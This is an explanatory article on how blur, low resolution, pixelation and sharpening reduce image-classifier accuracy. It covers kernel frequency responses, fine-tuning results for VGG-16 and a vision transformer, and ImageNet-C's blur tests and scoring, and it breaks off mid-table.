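# Blur, low resolution and sharpening in image classification

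## What blur, low resolution and sharpening do to an image

An image classifier is a program that identifies what a photograph shows by choosing from a fixed list of names, such as goldfish, teapot and school bus. Classifiers lose accuracy when the photograph is out of focus, has few pixels or has been sharpened too much, often even when a person can still name the subject. Researchers have measured these losses since at least 2016. Their results are easier to understand if you know what each kind of damage removes from an image, which requires a little optics and some arithmetic with striped patterns.

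Most of these classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers on labelled photographs until the outputs mostly match the labels. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small learned filters over the image, layer after layer. AlexNet, a CNN from the University of Toronto, made the design famous in 2012 through its result in a contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images. The contest used only 1,000 of ImageNet's classes, and "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always means accuracy on those classes.

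A network gives each of the 1,000 classes a score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose true class gets the highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose true class is among the five highest. Random guessing would get 0.1% top-1 and 0.5% top-5. A high top-5 accuracy is much easier to reach, so a top-5 figure from one experiment is not comparable with a top-1 figure from another.

The photographs in ImageNet are mostly sharp because they came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) points out that people choose what they upload, often the best of several attempts. The test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so a high ImageNet score is evidence that a model can classify good photographs, but only weak evidence that it can classify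 a shot from a robot or a badly focused phone.

### Stripes

In a pattern of light and dark stripes that shade smoothly into each other, the spacing is the distance in pixels from the middle of one light stripe to the middle of the next. Spatial frequency, f, is one divided by that spacing, in cycles per pixel. Stripes 32 pixels apart have a frequency of about 0.03, and stripes 4 pixels apart, 0.25. Contrast is the difference in brightness between the light and dark stripes.

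Any image, however irregular, is a sum of striped patterns with different spacings, directions, positions and strengths. The Fourier transform finds these patterns, and Nayar (2022) stresses in *Image Processing II*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, that nothing is lost in converting pixels to stripes and back. Broad stripes carry the overall layout of light and dark, while fine ones carry details such as fur, lettering and crisp edges. Photographs of the everyday world have most of their energy in the broad patterns, according to *Linearity, Fourier, Aliasing and deblurring*, a textbook chapter from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. This is partly why a fairly blurred photograph still looks like the same scene.

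### Blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The table of weights is called the blur kernel, and applying it at every pixel is called convolution. A single point of light blurs into a smudge with the same pattern as the kernel.

In the textbook chapter's two-pixel example, the blur gives each pixel 0.8 of its own value plus 0.2 of its neighbour's. Two equal pixels stay the same, while +1 and −1 become +0.6 and −0.6, which is the same pattern with 60% of its contrast. Larger images behave the same way. Convolution can weaken a stripe pattern or shift it sideways, but it cannot change the spacing or create a spacing that was absent. So one curve, the frequency response, describes a symmetric blur completely by giving the share of contrast that survives at each frequency.

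For a Gaussian blur, whose kernel is bell-shaped with standard deviation σ in pixels, the curve is another bell:

response = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

At σ = 1, stripes 4 pixels apart keep 29% of their contrast. At σ = 2 they keep 0.7%, since doubling σ multiplies the exponent by four. Stripes 32 pixels apart still keep 93% at σ = 2. Blur is called a low-pass filter because it weakens fine patterns much more than broad ones.

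A lens focused at the wrong distance has a different kernel. Light from one point leaves the lens as a cone that narrows to a tip. A sensor in front of the tip or behind it cuts across the cone and records a disk. *Notes on Images and Communication* (Martynov, 2026) gives the disk's radius as the lens radius times the sensor's distance from the tip, divided by the distance from lens to tip. Experimenters usually imitate defocus with a kernel of this shape, constant inside a circle of radius r and zero outside.

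Because the disk has a sharp rim, its response falls to zero and then goes negative, unlike the Gaussian's. Barolle, Scholler and colleagues (2021), in *Manifestation of aberrations in full-field optical coherence tomography*, give the formula for strong defocus as 2J₁(x)/x, where J₁ is a Bessel function, a wave that dies away as x grows. With x = 2πrf, the response first reaches zero at about f = 0.61/r. Where it is negative, light stripes come out dark and dark stripes come out light. At a radius of 4 pixels, the blur erases stripes about 6.6 pixels apart and reverses those between roughly 6.6 and 3.6 pixels apart. The table compares this disk with two Gaussians. The one with σ = 2 is the fair comparison, because it has the same standard deviation along each axis as the disk.

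| Stripe spacing | Gaussian, σ = 1 | Gaussian, σ = 2 | Disk, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 98% | 93% | 92% |
| 16 pixels | 93% | 73% | 72% |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 29% | 18% |
| 5 pixels | 45% | 4% | −13% |
| 4 pixels | 29% | 0.7% | −7% |

The reversal has a simple geometric explanation. A disk 8 pixels wide, centred on a dark stripe in a pattern with a 5-pixel spacing, also covers the light stripes on both sides, and they outweigh the dark one. Barolle and colleagues saw the effect when they imaged a wheel of spokes through a conventional microscope that they had put out of focus. Towards the hub, as the spokes got closer together, the contrast faded, vanished and then came back reversed. An out-of-focus photograph can therefore contain false fine structure, which a Gaussian blur never produces.

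The disk is a simplified model of the blur from a real lens. *FlashReFocus* (2026), a paper on refocusing photographs by computer, says it leaves out the actual shape of the aperture, lens aberrations, near objects that hide parts of far ones, and processing inside the camera. The disk's diameter also varies with distance, growing with the difference between one over the object's distance and one over the focus distance. With a lens focused at 2 metres, an object a metre too near gets a disk three times as wide as one a metre too far. One photograph therefore needs many kernels, but a typical experiment applies a single kernel everywhere. MIT CSAIL's *Neighborhood operations and convolution* gives the same warning about real optical blur in general. *Defocus Aberration Theory Confirms Gaussian Model in Most Imaging Devices* (2026) calculates that the disk's zeros appear only once the defocus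 passes a threshold, and concludes that the Gaussian model fits most devices. The disk is the better model for strong defocus, though the Gaussian may well be better for slight defocus.

Blur can weaken detail or destroy it completely. The Gaussian's response never reaches zero, so in theory every stripe survives. Martynov notes that weakened detail can remain visible if the noise is low enough. In practice, an image file usually stores brightness in 256 steps. If stripes 4 pixels apart have light and dark parts that differ by 100 steps, a blur of σ = 2 reduces the difference to 0.7 of a step, and rounding removes most of what is left. Where the response is exactly zero, as at the disk's first zero, no later processing can recover the pattern from the blurred image alone.

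### Fewer pixels

The finest pattern a grid of pixels can hold alternates light and dark from one pixel to the next, so it repeats every 2 pixels, or 0.5 cycles per pixel. This limit is the Nyquist frequency. Shrinking an image (downsampling) leaves fewer pixels to cover the same scene, so the limit moves to coarser patterns. When a photograph 224 pixels wide shrinks to 32, each new pixel is as wide as 7 old ones, and the finest pattern the small version can hold repeats every 14 original pixels.

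What happens to the finer stripes depends on how the software shrinks the image. If it first blurs the image enough, they fade to an even grey. If it only keeps every seventh pixel, they reappear as coarser stripes, an effect called aliasing. Stripes 8 pixels apart, sampled every 7 pixels, give exactly the same samples as stripes 56 pixels apart, so the two can't be told apart afterwards. MIT CSAIL shows aliasing in a photograph of a building front, where the rows of windows turn into bold curved bands that aren't on the building. Camera sensors get some protection because each pixel averages the light over its own small area, as Nayar explains, and some cameras add an optical filter that blurs the scene slightly before it reaches the sensor. A resizing routine has no such protection unless its programmer added it, so two 32-pixel versions of one photograph can differ a good deal.

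Classifiers usually expect a fixed input size, so software must enlarge a small image before the network can process it. Enlarging restores no detail. A 224 × 224 enlargement of a 32 × 32 image has 50,176 brightness values per colour, but the software computes them all from the original 1,024. Smooth interpolation produces something close to a blurred photograph. Repeating each pixel as a 7 × 7 block produces pixelation, which is one of the corruptions in the ImageNet-C benchmark. The hard edges of the blocks contain high spatial frequencies, so a pixelated image has fine detail from the block grid in place of the scene's own.

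### Sharpening

The usual way to sharpen an image starts, oddly, by blurring it. Unsharp masking compares the image with a blurred copy, treats the difference as detail, and adds more of it back. scikit-image's *Unsharp masking*, a page in the manual of a Python image library, has it in one line:

sharpened = original + amount × (original − blurred)

The library's "radius" is the σ of the Gaussian that makes the blurred copy, and "amount" sets the strength. For stripes of a given spacing, the formula multiplies contrast by 1 + amount × (1 − the Gaussian's response). If a photograph has been blurred with σ = 2, sharpening it with a radius of 2 and an amount of 1 raises stripes 8 pixels apart from 29% of their original contrast to 50%. Stripes 4 pixels apart go from 0.7% to 1.4%, a change too small to see. Sharpening exaggerates whatever is in the image, including grain and the contrast at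 edges, where a strong setting leaves bands that are too dark and too bright.

### How wide is a blur of 2 pixels?

How severe a blur is depends on its width relative to the size of the image and of the object in it. A blur with σ = 2 pixels is severe in an icon 32 pixels across but barely noticeable in a photograph 4,000 pixels across. Within one photograph, it may remove most of the detail from a bird 20 pixels long and have little effect on a dog that fills the frame. Resizing an image after blurring it also changes the blur width, so halving the image's width and height reduces σ from 2 to 1. Two experiments that both report "σ = 2" may therefore have tested blurs of very different severity.

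Vasiljevic and colleagues resized every photograph to 384 pixels on its shorter side, blurred it, and then gave it to VGG-16, a widely used CNN, at several sizes. With a blur disk of radius 8, top-5 accuracy was 61% when the shorter side of the input was 256 pixels and 23% when it was 512. On sharp photographs, the network scored about 91% at both sizes, so the larger size did not itself reduce accuracy. Missing detail is also an unlikely explanation for the 38-point gap, because the larger copy of a blurred photograph contains everything that matters in the smaller one. The copies differed in the radius of the disk, which was about 5 pixels in the smaller and 11 in the larger.

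### Three explanations

A classifier may lose accuracy because the image has lost the detail it needs. If two breeds of dog differ only in coat texture and blur has removed it, no classifier can tell them apart, and more training will not help. People should fail on the same pictures. If a person succeeds, the picture must still contain enough information to classify it.

The loss of accuracy may instead come from the training data. A network trained only on sharp photographs has not learned to connect a blurred teapot with the word "teapot", and its filters may respond to blurred input in ways that the later layers cannot use. If so, adding blurred photographs to the training set should restore much of the lost accuracy, though perhaps only for blurs that resemble the ones in training.

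The network may instead fail on blurred images because it relies on fine detail where coarse shape would be enough. An elephant's outline survives heavy blur, but a network that has learned to identify elephants by their wrinkled skin will still fail to recognize the animal. If this explanation is right, training that discourages the use of fine detail should help the network classify blurred images even when the training set contains none.

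In 2016, Vasiljevic and colleagues considered missing detail, unsuitable training and a defect in network design as possible reasons why CNNs are less accurate on blurred images. A design defect is a broader idea than reliance on fine detail. They also noted that CNNs do well on CIFAR-100, a small benchmark of 32 × 32 pixel images. This counts against any claim that CNNs cannot work without fine detail, though choosing among 100 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000.

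More than one of these explanations can hold for the same photograph. Missing detail is the easiest to isolate, because experimenters can test for it by retraining the network and by showing the photograph to people. Unsuitable training and reliance on fine detail are much harder to separate, because training on sharp photographs rewards any use of fine detail that raises the score, and so tends to produce that reliance. Fine-tuning a network on blurred photographs changes both at once. To separate them, an experimenter has to discourage the use of fine detail by some means other than blur, then test the network on blur it has not been trained on.

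## Networks trained on sharp photographs and tested on blurred ones

In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) ran what they called the first large-scale test of trained classifiers on damaged photographs. They tested four existing CNNs trained on ImageNet: a copy of AlexNet, a slightly improved network of the same depth called VGG-CNN-S, the much deeper VGG-16, and GoogLeNet. The test used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, in versions with noise, low contrast, two kinds of compression, and Gaussian blur at every whole-number σ from 1 to 9.

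Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. All four networks lost a good deal of accuracy even at moderate blur, though VGG-16 lost the least. JPEG compression made little difference until the quality setting dropped below 10 out of 100. VGG-16 correctly labelled one sharp photograph "Persian cat" but labelled it "toy poodle" when it was blurred at σ = 2. The blur was slightly weaker than that number suggests, because Dodge and Karam cut each kernel off at a window four standard deviations wide, so the true spread works out to about 12% less than the stated σ.

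Dodge and Karam compared VGG-16's filter responses to a sharp photograph of a cat and a blurred version of it. The responses differed only slightly in the first convolutional layer but a great deal in the last. They concluded that small early differences grow as they pass through the layers. Noise, unlike blur, already produced strong responses in many first-layer filters.

Dodge and Karam guessed that the cause was the loss of texture, since a network may depend on particular textures to identify an object. The cat is consistent with this. At σ = 2, stripes 5 pixels apart keep only 4% of their contrast, so most of the fur's texture is gone while the animal's outline remains. But the cat is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that VGG-16 had no blurred cats in its training set. They couldn't tell which explanation was right because they didn't retrain any of the networks. They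 named training on low-quality images as the obvious remedy, but worried that it might reduce accuracy on good photographs and left it for later.

Vasiljevic and colleagues tried that remedy the same year, after measuring how a wider range of blurs affected the unmodified VGG-16. They used disks for defocus, straight lines for motion, and random squiggles on a 17 × 17 pixel grid for camera shake. With the shorter side of the input at 256 pixels, top-5 accuracy was 90.88% on sharp photographs, 81.48% with a disk of radius 4 and 60.97% with a disk of radius 8. It was 69.02% with camera shake and 83.32% with a horizontal smear 8 pixels long.

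The exact shape of the kernel seems to matter less than its width. VGG-16 scored 60.97% with a disk of radius 8 and 62.38% with a Gaussian of σ = 4, which has the same standard deviation along each axis. The scores differ by only 1.41 points, even though the disk reverses the contrast of some fine stripes and the Gaussian doesn't.

### Width at the network's input

At 512 pixels the radius-8 score drops to 22.52%. Resizing a blurred photograph also resizes the blur disk, so the radius here is 5.3 pixels in the smaller version and 10.7 in the larger. The table extends this comparison to the other defocus blurs, sorted by final radius.

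| Disk radius at the network's input | Top-5, shorter side 256 | Top-5, shorter side 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| 1.3 pixels | 88.1% | – |
| 2.7 pixels | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| 4 pixels | 72.7% | – |
| 5.3 pixels | 61.0% | 66.9% |
| 8 pixels | – | 40.6% |
| 10.7 pixels | – | 22.5% |

In the row for 5.3 pixels, the 512-pixel version began with a blur of radius 4 and the 256-pixel version with a blur of radius 8, so the larger version contains detail that the smaller one has lost. It scores only 6 points higher. Doubling the final radius without changing the detail lowers the score by 38 points. The comparison isn't perfect, because objects are also twice as large in the 512-pixel version, but sharp photographs score the same at both sizes. For VGG-16, the width of the blur in input pixels mattered far more than the amount of detail the blur had removed.

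Shrinking a blurred photograph can therefore help. The usual practice for VGG-16 at the time was to average its predictions at 256 and 512 pixels, which gave the best score on sharp photographs (92.17%). Once the disk radius reached 4, using 256 pixels alone was better. Shrinking further to 128 pixels helped only against the heaviest blur in the test, a Gaussian with σ = 8, where accuracy rose from 17.39% to 30.15%. It lowered accuracy in every other case, including on sharp photographs, where accuracy fell to 76.07%. Vasiljevic and colleagues attributed the drop to objects becoming smaller than those in the training photographs.

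Newer networks show the same dependence on blur width. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026), three CNNs classified wheelchairs as manual or powered in 194 test photographs. Blurring the photographs at the network's input resolution reduced scores much more than blurring them before shrinking. In the tests on microscope images of cells in *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026), blurring before or after resizing made only a modest difference when the blur width was matched at a common scale.

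### Confidence

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with low confidence. VGG-16 converts its scores into 1,000 probabilities that add up to one, and entropy measures how evenly it divides them:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

The entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and 6.9 if all 1,000 classes have equal shares. Vasiljevic and colleagues found an average of 1.18 on sharp photographs, 2.61 after blurring with a disk of radius 4 and 3.80 with radius 8. An even split over about 3 classes would give 1.18, and one over about 45 classes would give 3.80. The network therefore became far less certain as it became less accurate. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggested that a camera application could ask the user for another picture when the entropy is high.

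They also tested a ResNet, a newer CNN design, on the same defocus blurs. Its top-5 accuracy at 256 pixels fell from 92.89% to 66.14%, a loss of 27 percentage points compared with VGG-16's 30, so the result isn't due only to VGG-16's accuracy or age. However, they reported entropy only for VGG-16.

A higher average entropy is good evidence that a batch of photographs has something wrong with it. Catching individual mistakes is harder, because a correct guess on a blurred photograph may also have low confidence. The relevant measure is how often a correct guess gets more confidence than an incorrect one when you pick one of each at random. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured this using the probability of the top class as the confidence. For a ResNet-50 the figure was 0.876 on sharp photographs and 0.828 on the blurred ones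 in ImageNet-C. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, it was 0.878 and 0.853. (A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and lets every patch draw on information from all the others.)

Confidence therefore remains useful under blur, but the ResNet-50 gives a wrong guess higher confidence than a right one in about one pair in six, compared with one in eight on sharp photographs. Blur also produces many more wrong guesses, and a system that accepts every guess above a fixed confidence will still accept some of them.

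### Fine-tuning on blurred photographs

To find out how much of the loss came from the training set, Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16, meaning they trained the finished network a little further, with three passes over the ImageNet training photographs. In the main run, they left some photographs sharp and blurred the rest with disks of radius 2, 4, 6 or 8, in equal shares. Top-5 accuracy on the radius-8 blur rose from 60.97% to 87.01%. Accuracy on sharp photographs fell by only 0.3 points, to 90.59%, so Dodge and Karam's worry about such a loss was largely unfounded at this input size. At 512 pixels, the same mix raised radius-8 accuracy from 22.52% to 81.54%, but accuracy on sharp photographs fell by nearly 3 points.

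Other runs used other mixes. The rows of this table are training sets and the columns are test sets, all at 256 pixels.

| Fine-tuned on | Sharp | Disk, r = 4 | Disk, r = 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal, 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 90.9% | 81.5% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Sharp and r = 4 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 66.9% | 73.2% | 81.1% |
| Sharp and r = 2, 4, 6, 8 | 90.6% | 89.4% | 87.0% | 80.8% | 80.7% |
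| Sharp and r = 8 | 91.0% | 85.4% | 87.9% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| Only r = 8 | 16.1% | 67.0% | 88.4% | 60.5% | 28.0% |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.6% | 87.8% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The network trained only on radius 8 blur had the best score of all on its own blur, 88.43%, but scored only 16.10% on sharp photographs. Missing detail can't explain the drop, because a sharp photograph contains all the detail in its blurred copy. Unfamiliar input alone must therefore be able to lower a network's accuracy by more than 70 points.

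Vasiljevic and colleagues describe "a fair amount of generalization" between blurs, which slightly overstates some of the results. Training on sharp photographs and radius-4 defocus blur recovered 6 of the 30 points lost at radius 8. Training on camera shake gave a much higher radius-8 score, 82.36%, although it included no defocus blur. A plausible reason is that the shake kernels fit a grid 17 pixels wide, the same width as a radius-8 disk, while a radius-4 disk is only 9 pixels wide. The shake training also used 10,000 different kernels, so the network was less likely to adapt to one in particular.

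Training on a mix of four defocus disks lowered the score on horizontal motion blur from 83.32% to 80.66%. Vasiljevic and colleagues think the likely cause is that horizontal motion flattens narrow vertical stripes but not horizontal ones, while a disk weakens fine stripes in every direction. Training on camera shake raised the horizontal-motion score to 88.52%. Camera shake follows irregular paths, but many of them presumably run mostly in one direction.

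Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned VGG-16 on smaller image collections, blurring half of the photographs in each batch. This made the network more tolerant of blur but not of noise. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy against blur or noise level, which is roughly the average accuracy over all levels. On Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, the area doubled from 0.35 to 0.71 for blur and stayed at 0.58 for noise. Training on noise instead raised the noise figure to 0.79 but the blur figure only to 0.40. A single network trained on both scored 0.68 on blur and 0.80 on noise, close to the networks trained on just one, so learning to tolerate one doesn't seem to rule out learning to tolerate the other.

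### A repeat with a vision transformer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the 2016 one on ViT-B/16, a newer network than VGG-16. "Adversarial" is slightly misleading, because they damaged the photographs with ordinary Gaussian blur or noise rather than the specially computed changes the term usually refers to. They fine-tuned separate copies of the network on 10,000 photographs with σ of 1, 2 or 4, then tested them on 1,000 new photographs with σ = 4.

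| ViT-B/16 on blurred photographs | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Fine-tuned at σ = 1 | 72.5% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| Fine-tuned at σ = 2 | 74.4% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Fine-tuned at σ = 4 | 75.3% | 92.9% | 95.4% |

The main findings from 2016 still hold. Training on blurred photographs improved accuracy on blurred photographs, barely changed accuracy on sharp ones, and did not help with noise. But the original transformer had less accuracy to recover. Without blur training, it reached 86.0% top-5 accuracy on blurred photographs, compared with 62.38% for VGG-16 under a Gaussian blur of the same nominal σ, though the two blurs may have had different widths at the networks' inputs.

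The benefit of training on mild blur also transferred to strong blur better than it had in VGG-16. Training at σ = 1 raised top-1 accuracy by 7.6 points, compared with 10.4 points for training at σ = 4. With only 1,000 test photographs, each top-1 figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could explain the order of the last two rows, but not the gain over the original network.

The advantage of newer designs isn't uniform. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) counted errors under the strongest defocus blur in ImageNet-C, with 50 photographs per class. ResNet-50 got an average of 43.8 of the 50 wrong (12% top-1 accuracy), ConvNeXt-V2, a much newer CNN, 36.1 (28%), and the transformer ViT-B/16 30.4 (39%). On the cell images in *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models*, vision transformers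 had the highest accuracy with and without blur, but their accuracy also fell most steeply as blur increased.

### How much of the loss comes from training?

Vasiljevic and colleagues concluded that most of the drop in accuracy comes from the mismatch between sharp training photographs and blurred test photographs. Their top-5 results support this. At 256 pixels, the radius-8 blur lowered VGG-16's top-5 accuracy by 29.9 points, and fine-tuning on the mix of disks recovered 26.0 of those points, or 87%. At 512 pixels, fine-tuning recovered 86% of the drop.

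Three extra passes of training might have improved any network, even without blurred photographs. No run used only sharp photographs, but the run with sharp photographs and photographs blurred at radius 4 is a useful substitute. It had the same number of passes and raised the radius-8 score only to 66.90%, so most of the 26-point gain must have come from strong blur in the training set. Deblurring the photographs with the known kernel also restored most of the original network's accuracy without retraining.

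At this blur, missing detail accounts for at most roughly the 4 points that fine-tuning didn't recover, since longer training might recover some of them too. That limit is perhaps surprisingly low. With a blur disk of radius 5.3 pixels at the input, the coarsest stripes to vanish are about 8.7 pixels apart. VGG-16 processes a square crop 224 pixels wide, which fits only about 26 such stripes across. Patterns coarser than that were evidently enough to put the true class among the top five for 87% of photographs.

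However, top-5 accuracy can hide the kind of mistake that missing detail should produce. Suppose blur makes five breeds of terrier impossible to tell apart, and the network always ranks those five first, in random order. Its top-5 accuracy on them is 100% and its top-1 accuracy is 20%. Fine-tuning could take a network from "some furry animal" to "one of these five terriers" and bring its top-5 accuracy on these images to 100%, even if the information that separates the terriers is permanently lost. The cat that VGG-16 classified as a toy poodle would also count as correct if "Persian cat" came second.

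There is some evidence that real errors cluster in this way. For each true class, Caglar and colleagues calculated the effective number of wrong classes its errors fell into, using the same conversion that turns an entropy of 3.80 into 45 classes. Under the strongest defocus, this number was 24 for ResNet-50 and 18 for ViT-B/16, compared with 46 for simulated errors with only weak preferences. The most common wrong class took 15% of the errors in ResNet-50 and 18% in ViT-B/16. Errors therefore favour particular classes but are too scattered for a top-5 score to hide all of them. The calculation does not show whether the favoured wrong classes look like the right one.

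The transformer experiment includes top-1 scores after fine-tuning, which are more informative than top-5 scores. Gao and colleagues' best network reached 75.3% on blurred photographs, while two versions of ViT-B/16 in Shin and Kim's experiments scored about 85% on sharp ones. If the networks are comparable, fine-tuning still left a gap of about 10 points. Lost detail may not explain all of it, because Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on only 10,000 photographs, about ten per class. But the gap is larger than the 4 points that remained in VGG-16's top-5 score.

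Vasiljevic and colleagues found that fine-tuning recovered less of the loss from blur in segmentation than in classification. A segmentation network must label every pixel, so it needs to find the outlines of objects, and blur smears brightness across those edges. The score was the overlap between predicted and true regions, divided by the area that the two cover together. Radius-8 blur lowered it from 70.0% to 23.1%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 43.0%. That is 42% of the loss, less than half the share recovered in classification.

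The evidence that most of the loss can be recovered is strong for identifying the rough kind of object under moderate artificial blur, but weaker for distinguishing similar classes. It does not show how much of the recovered loss was caused by reliance on fine detail.

### Inside the fine-tuned network

A network that gives the same answer for a sharp photograph and its blurred copy must stop distinguishing them at some layer. To find that layer, Vasiljevic and colleagues recorded VGG-16's activity at its five pooling layers, which reduce the resolution of its feature maps. At each position they marked every channel as on (positive) or off (zero), then counted how many channels differed between the sharp and blurred versions of one photograph.

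In the original network, many channels differed between the sharp and blurred versions of a picture at all five layers. After fine-tuning, the early layers still differed, but the two versions became much more alike at the fourth pooling layer and especially at the fifth. The network learned to produce similar late features from different early ones rather than undo the blur at the start. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest this may be because an early filter covers too small an area to detect that the picture is blurred, or because blur is easier to ignore once the features describe objects.

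This seems to clash with Dodge and Karam's finding that blur barely changes the first layer of the same network, but the two studies measured the change differently. Dodge and Karam compared response strengths under a mild blur, while Vasiljevic and colleagues counted switches between on and off under a much heavier one. A weak response that drops to zero counts as a full switch in the second method but makes almost no difference in the first. Both studies also relied on a single photograph for this part, so neither is strong evidence about typical behaviour.

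Two later findings about fine-tuning are not easy to reconcile. In their 2017 experiment, Dodge and Karam searched for images that would strongly activate individual neurons in a late layer of VGG-16. After fine-tuning, some neurons no longer responded to any image the search found, which suggests that fine-tuning had switched them off. Gao and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on blur, the correct class became the leading candidate at an earlier layer of the transformer.

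They then checked whether sharp and blurred versions also grew more similar in the transformer, as they had in VGG-16. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a small number of active features. The transformer became more accurate on blurred photographs after fine-tuning, but near its end, the features of a sharp photograph and its blurred copy were about as similar as before. Its late features may already have been fairly insensitive to blur, which would fit its smaller initial loss.

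## The blur and pixelation tests in ImageNet-C

The early blur experiments used different kernels, image sizes and scores, which made it hard to compare one network's result with another's. To fix this, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) published ImageNet-C, a fixed set of damaged photographs that anyone can download, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the 50,000 labelled photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers keep out of training, and damaged each one in 15 ways at five severities, producing 3.75 million images.

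The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are three kinds of noise, four blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather or lighting effects, and four others (contrast changes, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). None of them is sharpening, so an ImageNet-C score doesn't measure how well a network handles over-sharpened pictures. Plain Gaussian blur isn't among the 15 either. Hendrycks and Dietterich reserved it as one of four extra corruptions, which researchers can use to check a method during development without using the test corruptions.

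### How the code produces each blur

The paper describes the blurs by their everyday causes, such as a camera moving quickly towards an object, and gives the exact settings only in its code. YAMLE, an open-source machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy of that code. Its programmers rewrote the motion-blur routine, so YAMLE's motion-blur test may differ a little from the original.

Defocus blur convolves the image with a disk that has a very slightly softened edge. Motion blur averages pixels along a straight line, with the most weight in the middle. For each photograph, the code picks a new direction for the line from a 90-degree range.

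The frosted glass test applies a weak Gaussian blur, swaps each pixel with a random nearby pixel, repeats the swapping up to three times, and blurs again. The swaps scramble fine detail as well as weakening it, leaving small irregular patterns that weren't in the scene.

Zoom blur averages the photograph with a dozen or so copies of itself, each enlarged a little more than the last and cropped to the original frame. The edges turn into streaks, but the centre hardly changes, so a small subject there is mostly unaffected. At the highest severity, a point 70 pixels from the centre smears outwards over about 21 pixels.

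Pixelation shrinks the photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels and then enlarges it again without smoothing. The table gives the settings for photographs 224 pixels wide.

| Severity | Defocus: disk radius | Frosted glass: σ, farthest swap, rounds | Motion: σ along the line | Zoom: largest enlargement | Pixelation: width after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.7, 1, 2 | 3 | about 10% | 134 |
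| 2 | 4 | 0.9, 2, 1 | 5 | about 15% | 112 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.0, 2, 3 | 8 | about 20% | 89 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.1, 3, 2 | 12 | about 25% | 67 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.5, 4, 2 | 15 | about 30% | 56 |

The images in TensorFlow's *imagenet2012 corrupted*, a packaged version of the benchmark, are 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for an ImageNet classifier. For a classifier of that size, the radii in the table therefore apply at the network's input. They cover much the same range as the disk blurs that Vasiljevic and colleagues used with VGG-16, which had radii of 1.3 to 10.7 pixels at the input. At a radius of 10, the coarsest stripes that vanish are about 16 pixels apart, so only 14 of them fit across the image.

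A network with a larger input has to enlarge the images first. Enlarging them to 448 pixels doubles the radius of the strongest defocus disk from 10 to 20 pixels. VGG-16's accuracy depended heavily on the width of the blur in pixels, so the test isn't quite the same for networks with different input sizes, even though they start from the same files.

The pixelation test is fairly gentle by comparison. Even at severity 5, the image is reduced only to 56 pixels across, which makes each block 4 pixels wide. ImageNet-C therefore provides little evidence about how classifiers handle very small images.

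The extra Gaussian blur is very close to the defocus test. Its σ is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 pixels at the five severities. A disk's standard deviation along each axis is half its radius, so the defocus disks have standard deviations of 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5 pixels, and three of the five severities match exactly. AlexNet's average error is 78.7% on the Gaussian blur and 82.0% on defocus. Someone who develops a method on the Gaussian images has therefore already worked with images much like those in one of the 15 tests.

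### The two scores

Some corruptions do more harm than others, and a plain average of error rates would let the harshest ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted for difficulty by dividing each network's errors by AlexNet's. The corruption error (CE) for one corruption is:

CE = 100 × (sum of the network's top-1 errors at severities 1 to 5) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's)

If a network had errors of 30, 40, 55, 70 and 80% at the five severity levels of a blur, and AlexNet had 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%, the errors would sum to 275 and 395. The network's corruption error (CE) would be 275 as a percentage of 395, or 69.6. AlexNet's CE is always 100, and lower is better. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 corruptions.

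A network can get a low CE simply by being accurate on everything, including undamaged photographs. To measure how far accuracy falls, Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative CE, which subtracts the error on clean photographs at each severity:

relative CE = 100 × Σ(network's error − its clean error) ÷ Σ(AlexNet's error − its clean error)

Suppose the invented network has a clean error of 24%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Summed over the five severities, the network's error exceeds its clean level by 275 − 120 = 155 points, and AlexNet's by 395 − 217.5 = 177.5 points, so the relative CE is 87.3. The network makes about 30% fewer errors than AlexNet on this blur, but its error increases only about 13% less than AlexNet's when the photographs are blurred.

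### The results in 2019

ResNet-50 was the most accurate of the standard networks in the main comparison, with a clean error of 23.9%. Like the others, it was trained only on undamaged ImageNet photographs. Its average error on each corruption is its CE multiplied by AlexNet's average error on that corruption.

| Test | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's average error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's relative CE |
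|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 82.0% | 62% | 75 | 97 |
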